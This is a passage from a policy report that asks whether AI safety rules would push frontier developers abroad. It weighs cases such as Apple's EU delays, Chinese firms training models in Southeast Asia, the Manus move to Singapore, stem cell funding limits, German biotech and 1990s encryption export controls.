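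The Commission gave a different account. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), its spokesman said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. He said an exemption would have denied other AI agents an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

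Both accounts could be true. The law permits the launch but would then require Apple to share a valuable advantage, so Apple may prefer to wait. Apple still offered Siri AI to EU users on Macs, whose operating system the Commission has not designated under the DMA, which suggests that the law did matter. If Apple had only been behind schedule in Europe, Siri AI would probably have been delayed on Macs too. Apple and the EU held talks in July. MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple extended Siri AI to more languages in October, about a month after it reached American iPhones.

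AI law does not directly explain any of these delays. The first three came before the AI Act was law, and its duties for general-purpose models had not started when Meta and Apple withheld their products in 2024. Those duties had started by June 2026, but Apple blamed the DMA. The cases show that large companies will give up European sales for several months when they dislike a rule or can't tell what it requires, and that they usually come back. The companies didn't have to move any engineers to withhold their products or to release them later.

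### Threats to leave, and what followed

The best-known threat came from Sam Altman in London in May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would cease operating in the EU if it could not. Abiri cites Reuters' report of the remark as an example of companies using competition to resist regulation. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company then opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, and later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

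Altman was not necessarily bluffing. He was objecting to a draft, and the final Act was less strict on general-purpose models than the Parliament's version, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to leave under the rules he had complained about. He was also threatening to withdraw a product. OpenAI did its research in San Francisco, so it had no European development to relocate.

European companies had more reason to consider moving. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter warning that the draft Act could lead innovative companies to move their activities abroad. Mistral, the leading European developer of large models, had been founded in Paris a few weeks earlier, and it stayed there as the Act became law. Mistral's case is slightly better evidence than OpenAI's behavior because Mistral had a laboratory to move. However,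 moving would not have freed it from the duties that come with selling to Europeans.

California is a closer comparison, because its law covers some internal use and the leading American developers work there. In 2024, OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the prediction was never tested. SB 53, the lighter law that replaced it, took effect on January 1, 2026. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have kept theirs in Silicon Valley.

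That record covers less than a year and only a handful of companies. The duties are light enough that even a company that could move easily would have had little reason to leave. Published frameworks and confidential risk summaries have not caused a visible exodus. Predictions about SB 1047 and about waiting periods remain untested.

Developers had also spread their computers across other states well before SB 53. Elon Musk's xAI built its main computing site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and OpenAI's largest early project was in Abilene, Texas. Electricity, land and speed of construction are enough to explain these choices, so the locations of new data centers are not, by themselves, evidence that developers are leaving because of California's AI law.

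### Getty and the location of training

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is the clearest example of a developer benefiting in court from having trained a model abroad. Getty, a photo agency, sued in London in 2023, alleging that Stability AI, a London company, had copied millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. British copyright law covers only copying done in the country, so it did not apply to training on servers elsewhere.

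To get around the problem, Getty continued with a claim that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this claim in November 2025 because the model's weights did not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks, which had appeared as watermarks in some generated images.

The case supports the offshoring objection's premise that a rule can stop applying once the work takes place elsewhere, but it does not show that Stability AI went abroad to escape the rule. The company rented computing from a cloud provider, as most start-ups do, and the large clusters it needed were mostly in other countries. As far as the trial showed, it had not been training the model in Britain before, so it did not relocate anything.

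Copyright is a plausible motive for other developers, though. The AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the model was trained. Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU, and they expect companies to exploit this uncertainty by training elsewhere. OpenAI similarly warned the British government that costly copyright rules could send training abroad.

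Putting servers elsewhere does not always let a company avoid a local law. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because it had processed the data on remote servers. The court let the case go ahead, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from the state. That law protected people in Illinois, whereas Getty needed to prove an act of copying in Britain. Breaking a rule on internal use may harm no identifiable local person, which would make the rule more like the British case unless legislators tied it to the developer in some other way.

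### Chinese training in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies have moved a significant amount of training abroad because of regulation. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a report from the Financial Times, cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance train their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. The companies typically lease space from non-Chinese owners. They moved more training abroad after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

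American rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but they did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Singapore or Malaysia. This is ordinary regulatory arbitrage. The Trump administration had scrapped a planned rule that would have prevented this. One data center operator in Singapore called the arrangement "all legally compliant".

Opponents of AI regulation can fairly cite this as proof that training runs can move abroad. A developer can rent foreign servers without relocating its researchers, and two of China's largest technology companies did so within months of a rule change. Developers could easily avoid a law that applied only to training on domestic servers in the same way.

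Companies' response to export controls is much weaker evidence of how developers would respond to oversight. Export controls took away something the companies needed, and no amount of reporting or testing at home would have restored it. A developer facing an audit can submit to it and continue working. The closest equivalent in safety law would be a rule barring a developer from using its best model for research for many months, since that would also withhold a crucial tool.

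The companies also seem to have wanted little besides chips from going abroad. DeepSeek, which had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, continued to train in China. When a Chinese customer wanted a model adapted to its private data, the work stayed in China because Chinese law did not let the data leave. The companies split their work and moved only the parts that gained from moving.

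### Manus and the limits of leaving

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved more completely than any other company in this debate. It launched its agent in March 2025, and Chinese state media and the city of Wuhan called it "the next DeepSeek", according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). In April the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Manus then closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan and moved to Singapore. The business site TMTPost reported that more than 40 core technical employees had gone there and the company was laying off staff in China, where it still had about 120 (zhangxinyue, 2025).

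Accounts differ on why Manus left. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, says the founders wanted to avoid American scrutiny of investment in Chinese technology and to prepare for a multibillion-dollar sale. The US Treasury was reportedly reviewing Benchmark's investment in the company under new rules on sensitive AI technology. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Manus denied moving to get chips, pointing out that it doesn't develop large language models.

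The best evidence for the offshoring objection is in KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?*, which cites multiple reports that Manus mainly wanted to reduce its exposure to tightening regulation in China and to geopolitical risk. Manus had not explained its reasons publicly, so this can't be ruled out. But China's rules on generative AI cover services for the Chinese public and exclude research, so Manus could have escaped them by leaving the Chinese market, without moving its engineers. The move came within a few months of the American investment, which fits the explanation based on capital better.

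Moving did not put Manus beyond the reach of the Chinese government. Meta bought the company in December 2025 for about $2 billion. On January 8, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). The two founders went to Beijing in March to meet regulators and were then barred from leaving the country (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). On April 27, China's planning agency prohibited the acquisition (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

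Kam (2026) explains in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* how Beijing could justify this for a company based in Singapore. Regulators seem to have paid more attention to where the early research took place and who built the product than to the company's address. They also treated the founders and engineers as part of the technology, because such people carry knowledge with them, and worried that a sale could hide a company's Chinese origins while its value still depended on Chinese research.

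Former investors bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, and the Chinese company Tencent became its largest shareholder (Caixin, *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*, 2026). In June, Manus had been considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). By September, it was operating independently under its founders again (Caixin, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses*, 2026).

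Kam mentions MicoMind, another Chinese start-up, which distanced itself from American businesses after official warnings. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a wider chilling effect on Chinese founders who had hoped a base in Singapore would let them raise foreign money.

Manus did move its development abroad, but it is a poor guide to how an American developer would respond to a safety law. It was a small company building on other companies' models, and it moved for reasons that had little to do with safety. Its failure to escape Chinese control depended on China's willingness to hold the founders in the country, which an American government would find much harder to do lawfully. More generally, a government determined to keep a technology may have other laws it can use when a company leaves.

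### Laboratories and data centers abroad

Frontier developers have also opened laboratories in other countries, mostly where they could hire people. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and kept it there. In December 2024, OpenAI announced an office in Zurich along with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind's office in the city. Google had employed AI researchers in Zurich for years, and OpenAI went there for the people it wanted, though the move could be read as regulatory arbitrage because Switzerland has no equivalent of the AI Act. Meta's laboratory in Paris, inside the EU, also suggests that companies choose locations for hiring rather than to avoid regulation.

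Foreign data centers have more to do with power and money than with regulation. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. The United Arab Emirates offered energy and capital, and the project also served the American government's aim of spreading American AI technology. Two months later, OpenAI announced a smaller site in northern Norway that would run on hydropower. Norway was preparing to adopt the EU's AI Act, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen it to escape regulation. Anthropic's 2025 warning that developers might relocate overseas was also about energy.

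These projects could still strengthen the offshoring objection later. A developer that already has a laboratory in Zurich or a large cluster in the Gulf could shift work there more cheaply than one starting from nothing. It might do so gradually, by placing new staff and training runs abroad, without announcing a move.

### What the cases have in common

| Main cause | Withheld a product | Developed abroad |
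|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | ChatGPT in Italy, Bard, multimodal Llama | |
| Competition law | Threads, Apple Intelligence, Siri AI | |
| Copyright law | | Stability AI, though the motive is unproven |
| Export controls on chips | | Alibaba and ByteDance |
| Access to foreign capital | | Manus, perhaps with Chinese regulation as a further motive |
| Talent | | OpenAI in Zurich, Google DeepMind in London |
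| Power and capital | | OpenAI's planned sites in Abu Dhabi and Norway |
| AI safety law | | |

The empty bottom row is to be expected whether or not the offshoring objection is right. Suppose half of frontier developers would move abroad to avoid a 90-day waiting period, but none would move to avoid a quarterly risk summary. As long as governments ask only for summaries, the bottom row stays empty, just as it would if no developer were willing to move under any rule.

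California has had an AI safety law for eleven months, and the largest companies it covers are still there. That is evidence against stronger versions of the claim, such as the idea that any AI safety law will drive developers out. But these cases don't show how a frontier developer would react to a long wait or an approval requirement for its in-house research, because no developer has yet had to work under either.

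## Has biomedical research moved to countries with looser rules?

Some biomedical research has moved, but countries with strict rules mostly lost new investment and individual projects, rarely whole laboratories. The clearest losses followed bans and unpredictable delays. Limits on American funding for stem cell research held back the country's output for several years but led few scientists to emigrate. The 1970s safety guidelines for genetic engineering led to little more than a few short trips abroad. These cases are closer to in-house use of AI than cases of withheld products are, because most of the rules applied to the research itself.

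### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Obtaining them normally means destroying an embryo, so on August 9, 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. But the federal government pays for most academic biomedical research in the United States, and scientists who combined federal funding with private or state money for new lines had to keep two separate laboratories.

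In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the policy's effect by comparing stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that also dates from 1998 and that the policy did not cover. They counted later papers that cited 16 early stem cell articles and 51 early RNA interference articles, and sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States.

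Suppose, as an invented example, that American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers a year on each discovery. A few years later, both groups publish 200 a year on RNA interference, but on stem cells foreign scientists publish 200 and Americans only 120. American stem cell research has grown, but it is 40% below the 200 papers a year expected from the comparison.

The real shortfall was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the difference between American and foreign output was no longer statistically significant. The August announcement can't explain much of the 2001 drop, because a project takes roughly six months to a year to produce a paper. The new administration had put grant applications on hold earlier that year, so uncertainty may have done as much harm as the limits.

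American scientists found two ways around the limits. Leading universities raised private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Output at the leading universities fell by 33% on average, compared with 46% at other American institutions. Other scientists worked with partners in countries with looser rules. Papers with both American and foreign authors declined only in 2001, while papers with only American authors declined more.

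*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect on total American output. It compared each group of countries' share of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with the group's share of two related fields.

| Country group | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
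| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues covered the years to 2010, and only 42 of the papers they studied came out in the first five years, so an early slump barely changes the total. Furman and colleagues looked only at work that built on the first discoveries, where a slump would be most visible.

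They disagree more about what caused the recovery. Vakili and colleagues give much of the credit to state governments, which provided $250 million in 2007. But the recovery began in 2004, and the first state research grants, from New Jersey, were not awarded until December 2005. Private money and foreign partners must therefore have started it.

The last row of the table is better evidence for the offshoring objection. Countries such as Germany and Italy, which typically made much of this research illegal, had less than half the share of it expected from their work in related fields. A ban seems to have held back their research far more than a funding limit held back research in the United States.

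### Did stem cell scientists leave?

Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. According to Levine (2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*), he had already decided to leave when Bush announced his stem cell policy, and he cited political uncertainty as a main reason. News coverage presented him as the first of many scientists to leave.

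Levine surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists in 2005 and 1,029 other biomedical researchers a few months later. About 34% of the stem cell scientists who ran laboratories said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of laboratory heads in other fields. Working in a state with restrictive rules raised a stem cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. But only 15% of laboratory heads named state funding as the most important factor in a move, while 37% named the strength of the network of collaborators.

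The survey also asked about job offers, and Levine published the results in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), which is excerpted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). Heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times more likely than other laboratory heads to have had an offer from abroad in the previous year, and about 12% had both a foreign and a domestic offer. These figures count opportunities to leave rather than actual moves. A new and fashionable field also attracts more offers regardless of the rules, and only about a third of the scientists surveyed had worked with human embryonic stem cells.

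*Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences* (Riccaboni, 2021) found that major changes in the law had a "minor but noticeable effect" on where scientists actually relocated. It tracked their moves through the addresses on their publications from 1998 to 2008. Moves abroad by scientists working on human embryos rose briefly in 2003, but the increase was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Movement within the United States was clearer. California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004, and the share of relocating scientists who chose California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006.

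Even that overstates how completely people moved. A document from the California State Controller's Office (2008) lists Thomson among the scientists California had attracted, though he kept his main laboratory in Wisconsin. Critics also said California would probably have led the field without the money, according to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*.

Many scientists did less of the restricted work. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field because raising private money and equipping a second laboratory took so much time. Regulation slowed his research, but the work stayed in California, so his case is evidence of competitive disadvantage rather than of research moving abroad.

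### Genetic engineering under the American guidelines

American biologists had proposed limits on their own research a generation earlier. After they learned to combine DNA from different species (recombinant DNA), leading scientists called in 1974 for a pause on some experiments. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. These required stronger containment for riskier experiments and banned a few kinds, but they applied only to researchers who depended on federal money.

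Laboratories racing to make human insulin in bacteria responded to containment rules in different ways. Experiments with human DNA required the highest level of containment, which a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert did not have. In 1978 the team spent a few weeks at Porton Down, a British military research site with a suitable laboratory, but its experiment was contaminated. Genentech, a start-up near San Francisco, won the race with partners who assembled the insulin gene from chemicals. It could stay in California because the strictest requirements did not apply to synthetic DNA.

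Both teams were looking for a lawful way to continue. Gilbert's trip was temporary and took him to a more secure laboratory, so it hardly counts as a move to looser rules. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, after experience suggested the risks were lower than scientists had feared. In 1982 the Food and Drug Administration approved the new insulin in only five months, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025).

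The United States kept its lead in biotechnology under the guidelines. In a 1991 study, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment still considered the country the world leader. The office credited strong basic research and skill in turning that research into products, according to Eisner's *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology*. But it warned that regulatory delays and unclear policies could erode the lead.

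### Hoechst and the German companies

Hoechst, a chemical and drug company in Frankfurt, wanted to make human insulin by the same method. It applied for permission in 1984 but did not begin production until 1998. In between, politicians, officials and judges repeatedly stopped the project. The Green Party joined the state government of Hesse in 1985 and temporarily blocked building permits. Officials later approved the second stage of the plant and then reversed themselves, which Hoechst's chairman called "terrifying" and "ridiculous", according to The Scientist. In November 1989 a court ordered Hoechst to stop construction because parliament had not specifically allowed the use of gene technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*.

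By then, Hoechst had decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany. BASF, another German chemical company, chose Worcester, Massachusetts, for a $100 million research center in 1988. Bayer announced laboratories in Connecticut and California, and Henkel also chose California. The Scientist described this as an exodus and reported that Hoechst's nearly finished $38 million plant had been idle since 1987.

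AICGS (2011), a Washington institute that studies Germany, blames the strict Gene Technology Act of 1990 for stunting the country's biotechnology sector and sending research abroad. The dates don't fit that explanation very well. Hoechst and BASF made their decisions two years before the Act, and the court stopped Hoechst because Germany had no such law. The companies may have expected a harsh one. Williams's *In West Germany, Biotechnology Faces Its Day Of Reckoning* reported that a parliamentary commission had recommended a total ban on releasing genetically modified microorganisms. But years of not knowing what the government would allow probably mattered more than what the law eventually said.

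The same uncertainty affected companies differently. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011) summarizes a study of six companies that made up 80% of Germany's research-intensive drug industry. Bayer, BASF and Hoechst also sold chemicals and consumer products, and their managers could shift money to safer businesses or other countries. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim depended on drugs, kept investing in biotechnology and had more success with it. According to Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, Boehringer Mannheim concentrated its biotechnology work in Germany.

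Moving also hurt the companies more than they had expected. Their biotechnology researchers were now far from the colleagues who developed and sold drugs, which slowed new products and made it harder to share knowledge. When the German government became more supportive, the companies that had moved work abroad struggled to catch up with the more focused ones.

### Regulation, talent or the American market?

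Large drug companies had reasons besides looser rules to build in the United States. Horst Dieter Schlumberger, who coordinated biotechnology at Bayer, said that small American technology companies were an "invaluable resource" with few equivalents in Europe, according to BioWorld. He added that most of Europe's technology was in Britain. The United States was also the world's largest drug market. In 1994, Dolata asked whether the German laboratories in America were a flight from Germany or just reflected how multinational companies increasingly organized their research.

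Swiss companies provide a partial test. Ciba-Geigy gave up plans for a biotechnology plant in Basel in the early 1990s, after local opposition, and built across the French border. That move fits the objection that regulation drives work abroad. But in 1998 Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering by about two to one, and in 2002 Novartis, Ciba-Geigy's successor, still put its research headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to be near the universities and biotechnology companies there. Roche also bought a majority of Genentech in 1990 to acquire a leading research group already in California.

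Some of the German work eventually returned. Start Up's *Reversing the Flow of the German Brain Drain?* reported that scientists who had joined American companies were beginning to trickle back as German policy became friendlier. Hoechst's successor completed a third insulin plant in Frankfurt in early 2003 (Pharmaceutical Technology). By 2024, about 4,000 people at the site worked directly or indirectly on insulin (CHEManager, 2024). Germany lost more than a decade of production to the delay, but the delay did not permanently drive the industry out.

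The outcome was worse for genetically modified crops. BASF applied in 1996 for permission to grow Amflora, a potato modified to produce starch for industry, and the EU approved it only in 2010. In January 2012, BASF announced that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters from Limburgerhof, Germany, to North Carolina, close two smaller European sites and stop developing crops meant only for Europe. It expected to cut about 140 jobs in Europe.

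BASF said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology, so it made no commercial sense to keep investing in products for that market. The effects of regulation and public hostility are hard to separate here, because the hostility also slowed approvals. But the research remained legal, and BASF kept plant laboratories in Ghent and Berlin. It moved work to America because its customers were there. A frontier developer deciding where to use a model in-house doesn't have that reason to move, because it isn't selling the model.

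### Clinical trials in the European Union

The EU's Clinical Trials Directive of 2001, which took effect in 2004, resembles an approval requirement for AI more closely than the other cases do. A company or university needed permission from a national authority and a favorable opinion from an ethics committee before testing a drug on patients. A trial in ten countries required ten sets of applications, and each country could ask for different changes. University hospitals comparing two long-established drugs faced much the same paperwork as companies testing a new one.

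In July 2012, the European Commission criticized its own clinical trials law and proposed a replacement. It reported that applications to run trials had fallen by 25%, from more than 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,800 in 2011. Companies needed about twice as many staff to handle approvals, and their insurance fees had increased by 800%. The average delay before a trial could start had risen by 90% to 152 days, which implies an earlier average of 80 days.

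That is an extra 72 days, comparable to the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed for AI models. New frontier models now appear every few months, whereas a drug takes many years to develop, so 72 days is a small part of the total. Even so, sponsors seem to have cared about the delay, or at least about the costs that came with it.

The Commission also wrote that it would be wrong to attribute the fall solely to the directive, and mentioned higher wages and the need to recruit more patients. The timing supports that caution, since applications fell after 2007, three years into the new system and just as the financial crisis began. The EU's trial database started in 2004, so it has no comparable figures from before the directive. Nor can we tell from the fall in applications whether trials moved to another continent or never took place.

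American companies were sending trials abroad too, without any similar change in American law. In a 2009 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Glickman and colleagues examined 509 large late-stage trials sponsored by the 20 biggest American drug companies and found that the companies ran 157 of them entirely outside the United States. Lower costs and easier access to patients explain much of this. The companies still had to meet some American standards abroad, because the Food and Drug Administration accepts foreign results only if the trial followed good clinical practice.

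The EU replaced the directive with a regulation in 2014. Sponsors now file one application through a single portal, countries assess most of it together, and a country that misses its deadline generally counts as having agreed. The portal took so long to build that the regulation did not apply until January 2022. Europe's share of new commercial trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, according to a study for the drug industry's European trade association. The old system governed most of that decade, so the decline is weak evidence about whether the reform works.

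Since 2018, companies in China have been able to start a drug trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and the country's share of trials has grown quickly. China still reviews trials in advance, but it competed by making the review faster and more predictable, which European officials could also have done sooner.

### Primates, viruses and ethics dumping

Nikos Logothetis, a leading neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, announced in 2020 that he would move to a new primate research center in Shanghai. Animal rights activists had published undercover footage from his laboratory in 2014, and he stopped experimenting on monkeys there. In 2018 prosecutors charged him with mistreating animals, and the Max Planck Society, which funded the institute, restricted his animal research. The court later dropped the case in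 return for a payment.

Logothetis and some of his colleagues did move to Shanghai. But German law still allowed research on monkeys, and he complained mostly about the activists and the lack of support from his employer. The Shanghai center offered room for thousands of monkeys and expertise in modifying their genes. Logothetis was also 69, past the usual retirement age for a German professor.

Research on dangerous viruses shows how a funder can try to apply its rules to projects it supports abroad. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. A few months earlier, NIH had awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The project was not moved abroad to escape American rules, since the grant came before the pause and the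 bats lived in China.

The pause applied to American funding for research abroad as well as at home. NIH questioned EcoHealth about the Wuhan experiments in 2016 and let them continue on condition that the researchers stop and report if a modified virus grew much faster than the original. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. It also asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and never received them. In 2023, the US government barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous virus experiments in China and other countries of concern.

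American rules therefore formally applied in Wuhan, but American officials had no power to inspect the laboratory. They could only cut off its funding, which they did years after the experiments. A government trying to oversee a developer's in-house work abroad would have the same difficulty, and it usually couldn't cut off funding because it wouldn't be paying for the work.

Research funders use the term "ethics dumping" for research done in a country with weak oversight when the same work would be unacceptable in the researchers' own country. The European Commission popularized the term in 2013, mainly out of concern for people in poorer countries. It covers both deliberate evasion and cases where foreign researchers know too little about local conditions.

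John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, and his team combined genetic material from two women to prevent an inherited disease. American law effectively blocked the procedure, so they chose to transfer the embryo to the mother in Mexico, where Zhang said there were "no rules". The baby was born in 2016, and the next year the Food and Drug Administration warned Zhang to stop marketing the procedure.

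The EU responded by attaching conditions to its grants. Research outside the EU that raises ethical issues must also be lawful in at least one member state, and grant recipients are expected to follow a code of conduct for work in poorer countries. This prevents the most obvious form of evasion by scientists who need European money, but a privately funded clinic or a frontier AI developer with its own revenue can ignore the conditions.

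### How the cases compare

| Case | Type of rule | What moved | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, United States | Guidelines with a few bans | A few people, for a few weeks | Suitable laboratories |
| Stem cells, United States | Funding limit | Parts of projects and a few scientists | Expertise abroad |
| Hoechst and other German companies | Unpredictable delay | New laboratories and plants | American talent and customers |
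| BASF's modified crops | Very slow product approval | A headquarters and some jobs | Little European demand |
| Clinical trials, EU | Slower and costlier approval | Probably some new trials | Cost and access to patients |
| Primate research, Germany | Employer's restrictions and protests | One leading scientist and some colleagues | Better facilities, retirement |
| Virus research, United States | Funding pause | No clear move | The bats lived in China |
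| Zhang's embryo procedure | Effective ban | One procedure | None obvious |

Stricter rules generally led to more movement, but these eight cases can't establish that firmly, because they were chosen for being well known and leave out the many laboratories that complied without attracting attention. Uncertainty about the rules seems to have mattered almost as much as their strictness. American stem cell research was slumping before Bush announced his policy, and German companies left while waiting for a law.

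Companies mostly put new investment abroad rather than moving existing work. Hoechst did not close its Frankfurt laboratories in 1988, and drug companies do not usually move a trial once it has begun. A government that counted only departures would therefore miss much of the loss. It would also have to ask where companies were putting new laboratories, and what they would have built at home under different rules.

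The recombinant DNA guidelines are the closest precedent for light oversight of AI, although their bans and containment requirements were stricter than anything in the current state laws. Clinical trials and Hoechst's insulin plant are better precedents for approval requirements, and they give some support to the objection that regulation drives research abroad. The American stem cell policy has no good equivalent in AI, because frontier developers pay for their own research and a government can't control it by withholding grants.

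The fields also differ from frontier AI in ways that affect how easily work can move and whether anyone would notice.

| Field | Equipment | Secrecy | Number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | Ordinary cell laboratories | Low; scientists publish | Hundreds of laboratories |
| Genetic engineering | Modest laboratories, expensive factories | Mixed; patents reveal a good deal | Many companies and universities |
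| Clinical trials | Hospitals and patients | Low toward regulators | Thousands of sponsors and hospitals |
| Primate research | Animal colonies and specialized staff | Moderate; scientists publish results | Relatively few laboratories |
| Dangerous viruses | High-containment laboratories | Moderate; some results are sensitive | Relatively few laboratories |
| Frontier AI | Data centers costing billions of dollars | High, especially for internal models | A handful of companies |

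A data center costs far more to duplicate than a stem cell laboratory, and that expense should keep AI developers from moving. But biologists have to work where their cells are, while an AI developer can move training abroad and leave its researchers at home, as Alibaba and ByteDance did.

A move abroad by AI developers would be hard to detect. The stem cell studies relied on scientists publishing their results and listing where they worked. AI developers publish little about how they use their internal models, so outsiders could not count the experiments that had moved from one country to another.

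A single departure could matter more in AI than in stem cell research because AI has only a few leading developers. When Pedersen left for Britain, hundreds of American stem cell scientists stayed behind. If one of the leading AI developers moved its research abroad, the United States could lose a large part of its frontier research at once, even if every other company stayed.

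## Have technology firms and other industries moved to escape regulation?

Some companies have moved to escape regulation, and the clearest cases involve work that was cheap to move, such as writing encryption software, testing a few cars or registering a token sale. Stricter environmental rules have had a small average effect on where manufacturers produce. But regulation can reduce investment and innovation even when no companies leave, and some evidence suggests that European privacy law and French labor law have done so.

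### Encryption software written abroad

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption because officials feared that criminals would use codes the government couldn't break. Companies could generally export software with keys of up to 40 bits, according to CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997). A key is the secret number that unscrambles the data, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a skilled hacker to search quickly. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

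American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but foreign customers wanted it too. In May 1997 the computer maker Sun Microsystems said it would sell software from Elvis+, a Russian company founded by former Soviet space scientists and 10% owned by Sun. The Commerce Department then spent at least nine months examining whether Sun had given the Russians technical help, which would have brought the software under American controls. *Sun to hold Elvis+ export* (EKR, 1998) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article on the delay. Sun's lawyers had advised that it needed no permission, but the US government was a major customer, so Sun waited. The manager behind the plan left to start a security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+ and much of its development team.

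Network Associates, a security company, had more success. In March 1998 its European subsidiary began selling a version of PGP, an encryption program, that the Swiss company cnlab had developed from Network Associates' published source code. The Los Angeles Times' *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption* called the deal an attempted "end run" around the export ban. The Swiss version used 128-bit keys when the export limit was 56 bits, and Network Associates started shipping it before the Commerce Department replied to its notice, according to Tech Monitor.

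RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999, after months of negotiation with the Commerce Department had secured the government's agreement. It hired two well-known Australian cryptographers to run the subsidiary's technical work. The subsidiary could sell encryption of any strength as long as its products contained no American technology and no American employees worked on them, according to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley*. Tech Monitor reported that RSA's president played down the export ban as a motive, but it is hard to see another reason for the company to bar its own best engineers from helping.

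As in the Getty case, the rule stopped applying once the work took place abroad, but this was an unusual kind of offshoring. The three companies paid foreign teams to do the work, so skills grew in other countries, but none sent its American researchers abroad, which the rules would have made pointless.

In September 1998, a federal advisory committee found that export controls on encryption were pushing American companies into arrangements with foreign suppliers and had helped German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli encryption companies (reprinted in Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*). Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier, held half of the European market for internet banking software. It had entered that market by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

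Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, 22% more than in December 1997. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the survey. The count is weak evidence of how much business American companies lost, because internet commerce was growing everywhere and foreign companies would have developed more encryption products anyway. A government study had found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets.

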